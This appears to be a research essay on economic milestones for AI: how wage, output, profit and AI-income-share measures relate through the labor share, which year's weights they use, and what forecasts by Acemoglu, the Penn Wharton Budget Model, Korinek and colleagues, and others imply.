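People sometimes use investment in data centers to measure AI's share of the economy. Epoch AI's research list puts US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent, but not all of this is for AI. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, puts all computing infrastructure at about 1.5 percent of GDP and attributes about 0.8 percent of GDP to AI. Epoch AI counts spending on computers above its 2015–2022 trend as AI-related.

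Even the 0.8 percent isn't output produced by AI. If the toy bakery buys an oven for 10 units, those 10 units pay for the work of the people and machines that made the oven. The oven itself contributes only when the bakery uses it to bake over the following years. Likewise, the money spent on a data center pays for construction, chips and cables. The AI's output will appear in GDP later, when customers pay for its services or for things made with their help.

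In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) distinguish investment in data centers from the services they provide. They calculate that services from new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment did, if customers keep using them as heavily and paying as much as they do now. Some of this output is already visible. The economics newsletter Apricitas reports that the output of the computing infrastructure industry, which includes data centers, rose by more than 15 percent in a year. The industry contributed 0.57 percentage points of the 4.4 percent annualized GDP growth in the third quarter of 2025.

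Investment can raise GDP growth long before AI does any useful work. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth, as reported in Slashdot's *Without Data Centers, GDP Growth Was 0.1% in the First Half*. The 92 percent figure probably overstates the effect on domestic production because much of the hardware was imported, as Carpinelli and colleagues show. Even so, a country that made its own chips could raise its growth rate for years by building data centers that nobody used.

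### Profit as a trigger

The best-known profit-based milestone comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. Its indicative threshold for a windfall is 1 percent of gross world product, the sum of all countries' GDP. If gross world product were $100 trillion, the round figure Davidson used, the threshold would be $1 trillion of pre-tax profit in a single year.

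A company's donations would rise in steps, like income tax:

| Profit as a share of world output | Donation from profit within this range |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | none |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | 50 percent |

A company with profits of 2 percent of world output would therefore give away 0.209 percent of world output, about a tenth of its profits. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits above 0.1 percent of world output, and they found no company in history that had reached 1 percent. Apple's profits were about 0.06 percent. Nvidia's profits of $120 billion are now around 0.1 percent.

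O'Keefe and colleagues measure profits against world output because a sum that looks like a windfall today may look modest in a much larger economy. A trigger stated in dollars would become easier to reach every year, even without better AI. But profits are easy to manipulate. A company could reduce them with unnecessary investment or shift them to affiliates that hadn't signed the agreement. The company's stock market value would be harder to push down without upsetting shareholders, but a trigger based on it could require donations in a year when the company made no profit.

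Revenue is a less suitable numerator, as a slip in the proposal shows. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with profits of 10 percent of world output and a profit margin of 20 percent, and conclude that it would receive at least half of the world's revenue. Its revenue would equal half of world *output*, but total revenue is much larger than output because companies sell to each other. In the toy economy, where sales are 130 and GDP is 100, a company with revenue of 50 would make 38 percent of all sales.

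A more basic weakness of a profit trigger as a measure of AI progress is that profits could stay low even as AI advances. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), a shorter paper on the same proposal, defines a windfall as profits that a firm couldn't earn without fundamental, economically transformative AI breakthroughs, and the 1 percent threshold is only a proxy for such profits. If ten companies offered equally good AI, competition could pass nearly all the gains to their customers, and none might ever earn a windfall even if their systems did most of the world's work. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has caused extreme concentration of wealth. That is a serious problem for a policy meant to prevent inequality, and it also makes the trigger a late warning.

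### The case for output

Suppose AI designs a cheaper battery. The engineers who would otherwise have designed it earn a tiny fraction of all wages, so a wage-based milestone would hardly change. But GDP would eventually include the gains to every company that used the battery. It would also include the savings from AI that makes machines such as ovens more productive, and sales of products that no human worker ever made.

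An output-based milestone also doesn't require anyone to decide how much of the work AI did when it shares a task with a person, as with the invoices. The milestone depends only on how much the economy produces, regardless of whether the bookkeeper loses the job, moves to another one or handles six times as many invoices.

These advantages apply mainly to growth milestones. An AI income share would count what the battery company paid for AI, perhaps a few thousand dollars, but miss almost all of the battery's value to its users. A profit trigger would also miss that value unless a single company kept most of the gains.

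### The case against output

The main objection is that output can lag far behind what AI can do. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarizes work by the economist Ben Jones on why even unlimited machine intelligence might speed up innovation only so much. New ideas still need physical experiments and regulatory approval, and people have to adopt the results. A reader of the newsletter Import AI argued that GDP would show the harm from AI only after it had happened.

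Some of the lag may never go away, because slow tasks limit the gains from speeding up others. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* suggests that making writing 100 times faster might only double the size of the economy. That would be true if writing took half of all working time. The other half of the work would still take as long as before, so the same workers could produce at most twice as much. An AI that far outperformed people at half of all work would then raise growth to 10 percent only for the few years companies took to adopt it, and would miss a threshold of sustained 10 percent growth.

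Output also depends on decisions unrelated to AI capability. Two countries with access to the same AI could grow at very different rates because only one allowed it to prescribe medicine and drive trucks. This is a reason to use output when forecasting how society will change, but a drawback when judging how capable or dangerous an AI system is.

GDP can jump for reasons unrelated to AI. The US economy grew at an annual rate of more than 30 percent in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. A growth threshold therefore has to specify how long the growth must last, and should preferably apply to the whole world. Changes in how GDP is measured can also alter past figures. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* notes that a 2013 revision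 raised the measured output of the 1990s by adding research and intellectual property to US investment.

GDP can also miss real gains. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by the economists Coyle and Poquiz on two such gains, free digital goods and higher-quality personalized services. If a free chatbot gives someone advice that used to cost $300 from a lawyer, the person is better off, but GDP may fall by $300 until they spend the money on something else.

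## Converting a share of wages into a share of output

Multiplying a share of wages by labor's share of output converts it into a share of output, so a wage-based milestone can be compared with an output-based one. Two more multiplications give the effect on productivity. The labor share must be applied exactly once, but published estimates apply it at different steps, and one headline figure omits it.

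### What half of all wages is worth in output

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, a task's weight in wages is its expenditure share divided by the labor share. Turning this around gives a rule for any group of human tasks:

share of output = labor share × share of wages

Half of all wages is therefore 0.60 × 0.50 = 30 percent of output. Going the other way, an AI that reached half of output by doing human tasks alone would have to do 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 83 percent of all work, measured by pay. The results change with the labor share:

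| Labor share (percent) | Source | Half of wages as a share of output (percent) | Share of wages needed for half of output (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0 | Korinek and colleagues | 30.0 | 83 |
| 52.8 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 26.4 | 95 |
| 51.0 | Federal Reserve | 25.5 | 98 |
| 49.6 | Main Street Independent | 24.8 | more than 100 |

Using a labor share of 51 percent instead of 60 lowers the value of half of all wages only from 30 to 25.5 percent of output. But it raises the share of wages needed to equal half of output from 83 to 98 percent, so the work that AI can leave to people shrinks from a sixth of all pay to a fiftieth. The additional work that AI must do probably includes the work that is hardest to automate, so the choice of labor share could move a forecast by years. Half of output is also a poor threshold because it is out of reach at a labor share of 49.6 percent,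 and a small data revision could make it reachable again.

The 52.8 percent figure covers only nonfarm business, and half of that sector's output is 38 percent of GDP. The figure also counts the self-employed, so the 95 percent applies to their work as well as that of employees.

The conversion also goes wrong when the wage figure and the labor share count different kinds of pay. Workers in the occupations covered by OpenAI's GDPval benchmark earn about $3 trillion a year, or about a quarter of US wages. At a labor share of 51 percent, a quarter of all pay would be about 13 percent of GDP, but $3 trillion is only about a tenth. Most of the gap is benefits, which the 51 percent includes and the $3 trillion doesn't. If benefits rise in step with wages, 13 percent is the better figure, because an employer who no longer needs a worker also stops paying for the worker's health insurance.

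### From a share of output to a gain in productivity

Reaching 30 percent of output in this sense doesn't make the economy 30 percent richer. The gain depends on how often people use the AI and how much it saves them each time. Korinek and colleagues combine these in one formula:

gain in TFP ≈ labor share × share of labor tasks affected × share of those done with AI × log cost saving

They illustrate it with values for the start of 2030 from the middle one of their three scenarios. AI affects 30 percent of labor tasks, weighted by pay in 2024. People use it for 40 percent of the instances of those tasks, where an instance is a single performance, such as one contract review. Each time, it lowers the cost by 0.45 in logs. The calculation goes as follows:

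1. AI does 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of the work that people did in 2024.
2. That work accounted for 0.60 × 0.12 = 7.2 percent of all spending.
3. TFP rises by 0.072 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent.

A log saving of 0.45 means that the cost falls to e^−0.45 = 0.64 of its original level, a saving of 36 percent rather than 45 percent. Economists use logs because successive savings can then be added. Two log savings of 0.45 make 0.90, which is a total saving of 59 percent rather than 72 percent.

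Even this paper, which defines its weights carefully, calls the first quantity 30 percent of "the economy's tasks". It is 30 percent of the tasks that people do, or 18 percent of all tasks, counting machine work such as the oven's baking. A reader who took the phrase literally and didn't multiply by the labor share would get a TFP gain of 0.054 instead of 0.032.

The formula depends on how much cheaper a finished task becomes, whether AI replaces the worker or helps them. If a bookkeeper who checks an AI's drafts can finish a batch of invoices in one hour instead of six, the labor cost falls by five sixths, or 1.79 in logs, and the AI company's fee reduces the saving somewhat. Whether the AI replaces the bookkeeper greatly affects who receives the gain but hardly affects its size.

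An AI could also pass a wage-based milestone without raising TFP. Karnofsky's definition allows AI that costs about as much as the people it replaces. If the costs were exactly equal, the log saving would be zero, so the whole product would be zero too, even if the AI's share were half of all wages. A government could still learn something important about jobs from the milestone, but it would be a poor guide to growth.

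Some forecasts report gains in labor productivity instead of TFP, and the labor share also converts between the two. Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations with its model Claude and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional with and without AI. It converted the time savings to logs, then weighted each task by its share of working time in an occupation and by that occupation's share of the US wage bill. It assumed no savings for tasks that didn't appear in the sample. On these estimates, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percent a year if everyone adopted the AI of 2025 within ten years.

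Anthropic multiplied this by the labor share to get a TFP gain of 1.1 percent a year, assuming that companies would also invest in more capital as productivity rose. The text gives a labor share of 0.64, but a chart caption gives the gain as 1.08 percent, which implies a share of 0.60 (1.8 × 0.60 = 1.08). This slip is harmless here. A bigger problem is that the time estimates left out work people did after the conversation, such as checking the answer. They also didn't allow for tasks at which Claude failed, and The Decoder reports that accounting for these failures later cut the productivity figure by about half.

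### Why the formula is only approximate for large changes

The formula applies Hulten's theorem, which multiplies a small improvement in an activity by that activity's share of the economy to estimate the effect on total output. The theorem also works for losses. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for 20 percent of all spending becomes 10 percent less productive, and output falls by about 2 percent once buyers and sellers have adjusted.

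In the original theorem, an activity's weight is its sales divided by GDP. The toy mill therefore has a weight of 30 percent and the bakery 100 percent, since a more productive bakery gets more bread out of its flour as well as its workers. An improvement that only saves labor needs a smaller weight. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) points out that this weight is the activity's labor bill as a share of GDP. The conversion therefore divides pay by GDP rather than by, say, total sales.

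The theorem is exact only for very small changes because the weights change as prices do. Suppose AI makes invoices ten times cheaper. The bakery might send more of them, or more detailed ones, but it has no use for ten times as many. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, so a tenfold fall in the price of invoicing roughly triples how much of it companies buy. Spending on invoices then drops from 1 unit to about 0.3. Another 10 percent improvement saves only about 0.03 units, whereas the first 10 percent saved 0.1. Using the original weight throughout, as the formula does, therefore overstates the gain.

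In the 2030 example the overstatement is small, 0.032 against an exact 0.029. Even in the paper's most extreme scenario, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 15 percent and the exact solution is about 13 percent. The error becomes serious at the scale that some AI forecasts have in mind. Suppose AI does all the tasks that earn half of wages, which is 30 percent of output, and lowers their cost by various amounts. The table compares the formula with an exact calculation at an elasticity of 0.5, assuming that wages and the cost of capital keep their old proportion:

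| Fall in the cost of the tasks | TFP gain from the formula (percent) | Exact TFP gain (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3 | 3 |
| 50 percent | 23 | 20 |
| 90 percent | 100 | 58 |
| 99.9 percent | 694 | 99 |

If the tasks became completely free, the formula would give an infinite gain, but the exact figure would be 104 percent, because the rest of the work would still cost as much as before and nearly all spending would go to it. So half of all wages can be worth a few percent of extra productivity or a doubling, depending on the cost saving, but not much more in this model.

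The ceiling depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of exactly one, the Cobb–Douglas case, spending shares never change and the formula is right for changes of any size. Above one, buyers shift spending toward the cheaper task, so the formula understates the gain. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates fall on both sides of one. According to Baqaee and Farhi, the tasks of different sectors are mostly complements, while companies within a sector are mostly substitutes. An AI that took over a few law firms would therefore be a very different case from one that took over legal work in general.

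Complements make the formula understate losses. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of about 4 percent of US GDP, so the theorem gives them equal importance. But shoppers can go to another store, whereas a large loss of electricity would stop work almost everywhere. When Baqaee and Farhi allowed for changing weights in the oil shocks of the 1970s, the estimated loss rose from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output. A task's small share of expenditure therefore doesn't show that the economy could do without it.

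### Where the labor share enters the calculation

The formula became prominent in the AI debate through a much lower forecast. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated as a working paper in 2024, estimated AI's effect on US productivity over ten years. The data came from early language models, so the forecast is dated, but later studies have copied the method. It has four steps:

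1. AI could do or greatly speed up tasks that earn about 20 percent of the wage bill. Acemoglu takes this to be 20 percent of GDP.
2. Using AI would be profitable for 23 percent of those tasks, which leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent of GDP.
3. AI saves 27 percent of labor costs, and labor is 53.5 percent of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4 percent.
4. TFP rises by 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66 percent.

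The third step makes up for the first, which appears to confuse wages with output. In the toy economy, 20 percent of wages is 12 units. Acemoglu's method treats those 12 units as part of 20 units of production, which also include 8 units for equipment, buildings and so on. AI saves 27 percent of the 12 units, or about 3.2 units. Dividing this by 20 units instead of 12 gives a smaller percentage saving, but the method then multiplies that percentage by 20 percent of GDP instead of 12 percent, so the economy still saves 3.2 units.

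Korinek and colleagues would apply the labor share to the exposed tasks instead, but the product is the same: 0.535 × 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent. They would also use a log saving in place of the 27 percent, which makes a modest difference. Omitting the labor share would give 1.24 percent. Applying it twice, once to the wage share in the first step and again in the third step, would give 0.36 percent.

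So Acemoglu's TFP figure is sound on this point, but the 20 and 4.6 percent figures need converting before they are compared with an output-based milestone. Under Korinek and colleagues' definition, they would be about 11 and 2.5 percent of output.

The same issue is easier to see in the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast, which presents the intermediate figure as a main finding. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, weighted each occupation by its earnings and by how much of its work AI could do. By this measure, generative AI could automate work that earns 40 percent of labor income. Arnon then assumed, as Acemoglu had, that the exposed share of GDP equals the exposed share of labor income. The study's first key point is therefore that AI could substantially affect "40 percent of current GDP".

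Applying the labor share at this step would give a very different headline:

- 24 percent of GDP at a labor share of 60 percent
- 21 percent at 52.8 percent, if that share also held outside nonfarm business
- 20 percent at 51 percent

Arnon also estimates that AI is likely to affect just under 10 percent of current GDP over time, after allowing for tasks where it wouldn't be profitable. That figure would fall to about 5 percent.

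The growth forecasts would stay the same, because Arnon, like Acemoglu, already multiplies the saving in labor costs by labor's share of income from the exposed tasks. A rough check supports this. Arnon expects AI eventually to affect around 15 percent of GDP and to save 40 percent of labor costs. With a labor share of 60 percent, TFP would rise by 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 3.6 percent, close to the 3.7 percent that Arnon projects for 2075. Without the labor share, it would rise by 6 percent.

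Arnon's 40 percent and Acemoglu's 20 percent are both shares of labor income, so the labor share does not explain the difference between them, even though converting Arnon's figure to a share of output gives a result close to 20 percent. They differ because Acemoglu left out tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent, while Arnon included them with a weight of 70 percent. Arnon also gave more weight to tasks that AI could do almost entirely. If Arnon had also included, at a low weight, tasks of which AI could do less than half, the result would have been 48 percent.

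Arnon states the equal-shares assumption in the main text but omits it from the key points, which are all that many people will read. On Korinek and colleagues' definition, AI was less than halfway to the milestone of "half of output", but someone who sees "40 percent of current GDP" next to that milestone would naturally conclude that it was four fifths of the way there. Even the lower figure counts all the work that AI could do in principle, whether or not anyone had handed it over.

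### When the two shares are about equal

The 40 percent is still valid if a task includes its equipment. A bookkeeper needs a desk, a computer and a heated office, so the weight of bookkeeping covers all of these. The bakery's total spending is then divided among its workers' tasks, and the oven has no separate share. If every task needs the same amount of capital per unit of pay, a task's share of wages equals its share of output. Half of wages is then half of output, and the 83 and 98 percent in the first table no longer apply.

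A milestone stated as a share of output is ambiguous unless it specifies whether a task's weight includes the contribution of the equipment used. Otherwise, "half of output" could mean half of all paid work or nearly all of it.

Equal shares also require that the work AI can do uses about as much capital as other work. The toy economy shows what happens otherwise. The mill pays its workers 15 of its 30 units of value added, and the bakery pays 45 of its 70. Suppose AI can do work that earns 9 units, which is 15 percent of all wages:

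| Where the 9 units of work are | Share of that firm's wages (percent) | Share of GDP if equipment goes with the work (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | 60 | 18 |
| Bakery | 20 | 14 |

The equal-shares assumption gives 15 percent for both, which is off by three percentage points for the mill and one for the bakery. Counting only the labor, as Korinek and colleagues do, gives 9 percent for both.

By Acemoglu's figures, the error also appears small in the actual economy. Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of the exposed tasks, compared with the 57.6 percent that Acemoglu uses for the labor share in 2018–2022. If both figures count labor income the same way, exposed work uses slightly more capital than average, and 20 percent of wages corresponds to about 21.5 percent of GDP. That is close enough for a forecast whose other inputs could easily be wrong by half.

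Deciding whether the equipment belongs to the task is harder. The bookkeeper's desk and office belong to the bookkeeping, because the bakery could give them up once an AI did that work. But a robot that kneaded the dough would do none of the oven's work, so adding part of the oven's 8 or 10 units to the robot's achievement would exaggerate what the robot can do.

Real estate is the extreme case because it produces 13.8 percent of US GDP with very little labor. If an AI could do everything that estate agents and property managers do, and the output of each sector's capital were credited to whoever does the sector's work, the AI would account for the whole 13.8 percent, even though the houses would provide the same shelter without it.

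## Which year's economy supplies the weights

Every conversion between wages and output must also specify which year's economy it uses. When machines take over a task, its price usually falls and the people who did it move to other work. The same task can therefore have a large weight in one year and almost none in another.

Farming is the clearest example of why the choice of year matters. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and machines now do most of what they did. Farm machines can therefore do about half of all human work if tasks are weighted by the jobs of that time, but very little if they are weighted by today's jobs, because few people still earn a living from those tasks.

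### Before or after the economy adjusts

The farming example comes from a discussion on LessWrong in which ParrotRobot (2025), in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, objected that OpenAI's definition of AGI was vague. ParrotRobot thought it would make no sense to say that farm machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and so preferred current weights, taken after the economy has adjusted to AI. On that reading, AGI has arrived when AI receives more than half of GDP and labor far less than half.

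Another user, robo, preferred base-year weights, which stay fixed at their values before AI changed anything. Suppose someone in 1800 could telephone 2025 and ask what share of the economy mechanized farming and top hats each take up. Both shares are tiny, so the caller would conclude that neither will matter much. With current-year weights, work that became cheap looks the same as a product that people stopped wanting.

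robo was especially worried about an AI that can do any remote job and becomes too cheap to meter, while human hands remain valuable. Nearly all spending on work might then go to nurses, cooks and plumbers. AI would do all of the world's office work and still have a negligible share of GDP. There is also a practical argument for robo's side: base-year weights already exist, whereas nobody can look up the weights of an economy that has yet to adjust.

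ParrotRobot answered that people in robo's world wouldn't say they had AGI, because AI couldn't do most of what they did all day. A definition with fixed weights also has no time limit. If ordinary software automated half of today's tasks over 50 years, it would meet the definition, although nobody would feel that AGI had arrived.

This is a serious objection, because if machines take over just 1.4 percent of the remaining work each year, half of the original work is gone after 50 years. Automation has also been a major part of ordinary growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of their TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

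People also take up new kinds of work. Web development, for example, had no weight in the 1950 economy. Trammell and Korinek (2023) warn in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that measuring how quickly machines take over the tasks in today's job catalogs may make full automation seem much closer than it is, because new and often harder tasks keep appearing.

### Why a threshold on current wages may never be met

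If a milestone of "half of all wages" doesn't name a year and is measured with the latest pay statistics, work that AI has taken over keeps dropping out of the calculation, because people are no longer paid to do it.

The AI that can handle the toy economy's invoices, payroll and orders can at first do 10 percent of paid work. A year later, the bakery has switched to it, and the people who did these tasks have moved to other tasks at the same pay. Wages still add up to 60 units, but AI can't do any of the work that now earns them, so its score falls to zero. If AI then learns a tenth of the work that people still do, its score returns to 10 percent. If this repeats every year for 20 years, AI will be doing 88 percent of the original work without ever having scored above 10 percent.

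AI can pass a threshold on current wages only if it learns new work much faster than employers hand the work over. The score measures the backlog, which is the paid work that AI could do but people still do. This is useful because a large backlog could mean that many people are about to lose their jobs. It is an odd measure of progress, though, because a law requiring a human accountant to prepare every payroll would keep the score up, and repealing the law would lower it.

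Karnofsky and Davidson both avoid this problem by naming a year for their weights, 2016 and 2020 respectively.

### When cheaper AI means a smaller share

ParrotRobot's threshold uses the AI income share, which doesn't drop to zero when people stop doing a task, because the bakery still pays for the AI. How much it pays depends on the price. Korinek and colleagues give a formula that links a task's weight in the base year to its current weight:

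current share of spending = base-year share × (cost of the task ÷ general price level)^(1 − elasticity)

At their elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is one half, so a task whose cost relative to other prices falls to a hundredth of its old level keeps a tenth of its old share.

Suppose AI takes over all the tasks that earned half of wages, or 30 percent of output, and everything else costs as much as before. The AI income share then depends on how far the cost falls and on the elasticity:

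| Fall in the cost of the tasks | AI income share at elasticity 0.5 (percent) | At elasticity 1 (percent) | At elasticity 2 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | 30 | 32 |
| 50 percent | 23 | 30 | 46 |
| 90 percent | 12 | 30 | 81 |
| 99.9 percent | 1 | 30 | more than 99 |

ParrotRobot thought an AI income share above half would mean that AI did more than half of all tasks. This is true in the middle column, where price changes don't affect spending shares. At a lower elasticity, AI's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, so robo's worry is justified. At a higher elasticity, an AI that does less than a third of the work can receive most of the economy's income.

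With an elasticity of 0.5, AI could do all of the toy economy's human work without meeting ParrotRobot's threshold for AGI. If AI did that work at a tenth of the old cost, and ovens and buildings cost as much as before, it would receive only 32 percent of spending. To receive half, it would have to cost at least 44 percent as much as the workers it replaced, so an economy that had reached the threshold could fall back below it as AI got cheaper.

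Computers have already gone through something similar. In a talk whose transcript the San Francisco Fed published as *Chad Jones* (2025), the Stanford economist says that computers' share of US GDP rose from about 2.5 to 3.1 percent in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 2 percent. Computers are everywhere, but their price fell faster than their number rose. Jones therefore doubts the common view that AI's share must go to 100 percent.

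The next table compares all three measures when AI takes over a tenth of the remaining human work each year and does it at a tenth of the old cost. It assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and a labor share of 60 percent in the base year.

| Years since the base year | Share of base-year wages (percent) | Highest share of current wages that year (percent) | AI income share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
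| 7 | 52 | 10 | 13 |
| 20 | 88 | 10 | 26 |

Only the fixed-weight measure reaches half. It is the best of the three for judging what AI can do, provided the milestone also addresses ParrotRobot's objection about slow automation.

One way to do that is to use weights from ten years earlier and update them every year. At a steady rate that automates half of all work in 50 years, machines would take over only 13 percent in any ten-year period. Automating half in ten years would take a rate of 6.7 percent a year, nearly five times as fast. Regular updates would also bring in new jobs such as web development. But a moderately fast transition might never count. At 5 percent a year, AI would take over 64 percent of the original work in 20 years, but the ten-year measure would stay at 40 percent.

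### Where the labor share ends up

ParrotRobot also expected labor to receive far less than half of GDP. Whether it would depends largely on how easily capital can replace labor.

Trammell and Korinek show that the labor share falls toward zero if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor rises above one, since capital can keep accumulating while the number of workers stays about the same. They put today's elasticity at one or less. An AI that could do everything people do would raise the elasticity, because a company could add machines without needing anyone to work alongside them.

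Trammell and Korinek also describe an exception, in which consumption could grow very fast while the labor share stayed constant. In this case, machines can build more machines without any help, but making consumer goods still takes both machines and people, with an elasticity of substitution between the two of exactly one. They set the case aside because it depends on the elasticity having that exact value.

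If people still do some essential tasks, there is a force in the other direction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe two opposing effects. Automating more tasks raises capital's share of income. But as capital accumulates, automated goods become cheaper, and spending shifts toward the work people still do. Economists call this shift Baumol's cost disease. It's one reason haircuts take up more of a budget than they would if they had become cheaper as fast as televisions.

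With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, their model gives a simple formula:

capital income ÷ labor income = (automated tasks ÷ human tasks)² ÷ capital per worker

If half of all tasks are automated and capital per worker is 1.5, in the model's units, the ratio is 0.67 and the labor share is 60 percent, as in the toy economy. Suppose automation then spreads to two thirds of all tasks. The labor share depends on how much capital has accumulated in the meantime:

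| Growth in capital per worker | Labor share (percent) |
|---|---|
| Doubles | 43 |
| Quadruples | 60 |
| Grows tenfold | 79 |

Aghion and colleagues also simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. People end up doing almost none of the tasks, but the work they still do is so scarce that labor gets about two thirds of GDP. AI could therefore never receive half of GDP.

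This result depends on the pace of automation. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), which also treats tasks as complements, capital's share of income can go to either zero or 100 percent as the economy approaches full automation. It goes to 100 percent if machines improve as quickly at the next tasks in line as at the ones they already do. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), as long as AI can do only some essential tasks, workers move to the others and earn high pay there. Once AI can broadly replace human thinking, physical equipment becomes the bottleneck instead, and AI takes a growing share of income.

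### When AI can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Suppose a baker's job takes 100 units of computing, and each unit could add $500 a year to output elsewhere. No employer would pay the baker more than $50,000 a year, because computers could do the job for that amount. But the baker would still earn something, because each baker who works frees 100 units of computing for other uses.

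People and computers then simply add to each other's output. If all human work is equivalent to 60 units of computing, and each unit produces one unit of output, the labor share falls as follows:

| Computing power (units) | Total output | Total pay | Labor share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 540 | 600 | 60 | 10 |
| 5,940 | 6,000 | 60 | 1 |

Wages in this example stay the same while the labor share falls almost to zero. Restrepo expects people to keep doing some work, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, because economic growth doesn't depend on it. But they keep it only while they do it more cheaply than computers could, so their pay has the same cap.

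The choice of weights affects when AI reaches a milestone. With base-year weights, AI reaches 100 percent as soon as it can do all the work, even if there are too few computers for it to do much of that work. The AI income share passes half only after enough computers exist, which could be years later.

Restrepo's conclusion that the labor share goes to zero assumes that an AI version of everything is good enough. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) considers goods that are valuable partly because a person provides them, such as a live concert. In its example, consumers can get up to 10 units of satisfaction from what machines make but at most 1 from what people make. The labor share still rises from 12 percent when there are 2 units of machine-made goods per person to 52 percent at 5 units and 99 percent at 10, because people who have so much of everything else would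 rather spend their money on another concert.

Forethought still thinks the labor share will probably fall, because machines will make new things as well as more of the same. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their income on songs. Instead, inventors came up with cars and smartphones. The argument is persuasive for most products, but it's harder to apply to sports, where many fans care more about who is playing than how well they play.

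### Why a falling labor share doesn't mean falling wages

The labor share says how income is divided, and the wage level says how much workers can buy. The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

average pay per hour = labor share × output per hour

If the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent, pay still rises as long as output per hour grows by more than 20 percent. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, while GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. If GDP without AI is set at 100, workers as a group receive 45 percent of 132, or 59.4, instead of 60, so their total pay is only about 1 percent lower even though their share has fallen by a quarter. But wages in office and professional work end up 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and other wages 34 percent higher.

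Restrepo goes further, arguing that average wages after AGI would be at least as high as before it. Suppose 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI, where they produced things the old way and earned their old wages. If average wages outside were lower, the move would raise total output. But an efficient economy already employs everyone where they add the most, so average wages outside can't be lower. Individual workers can still lose a lot, especially when AI learns the last task that only people with their skill could do.

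The argument also assumes that skills and computing power are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would need land and energy too, and would have to outbid data centers for them. Restrepo thinks the resulting harm to workers would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

Trammell and Korinek are less confident about wages. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, abundant capital makes human work more valuable and wages rise quickly. But better robots can draw investment away from the tools that workers use. In one of their models, where a third of the income from work done with such tools goes to capital, wages fall unless workers' own productivity grows at least half as fast as the efficiency of robots.

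Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline in the US labor share accounted for about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because the automation behind it raised output more than enough to offset labor's smaller share. They also estimate that a further decline would raise average wages in the United States and in all eleven other rich countries they studied.

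These estimates are fragile because they depend on the unit used to measure capital. To a first approximation, their formula multiplies the labor share by the logarithm of capital per hour of work. That logarithm is about 5 if capital is in dollars but negative if it's in thousands of dollars, in which case the formula could imply that a falling labor share lowers wages. The historical record is firmer evidence, since US wages grew over those decades while the labor share fell.

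Autor and Kausik add that their result applies only when new technology or additional capital causes the decline in labor's share. If companies instead gain the power to charge higher prices or pay workers less, output doesn't grow to make up for the smaller share, so wages fall.

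## Income that goes to capital, land and profit

When labor's share of income falls, some other share has to rise. In the toy economy, the non-labor shares total 40 units. A milestone of "half of output" counts these units too, so anyone who uses it has to decide what it would mean for AI to "perform" them. An AI can do a bookkeeper's job, but it's hard to see how it could perform the part of output that is paid as rent on land.

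### What the other 40 units pay for

Suppose that the machines, buildings and software of the mill and the bakery are worth 300 units, that they lose 5 percent of this value each year, and that there are no taxes. The 40 units might then divide up like this:

| Part | Toy economy (units) | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 15 | 17 percent of GDI in early 2026 |
| Return on machines, buildings and software | 15 | no official figure |
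| Rent on land and natural resources | 5 | under 5 percent of income |
| Profit from market power | 5 | no official figure |

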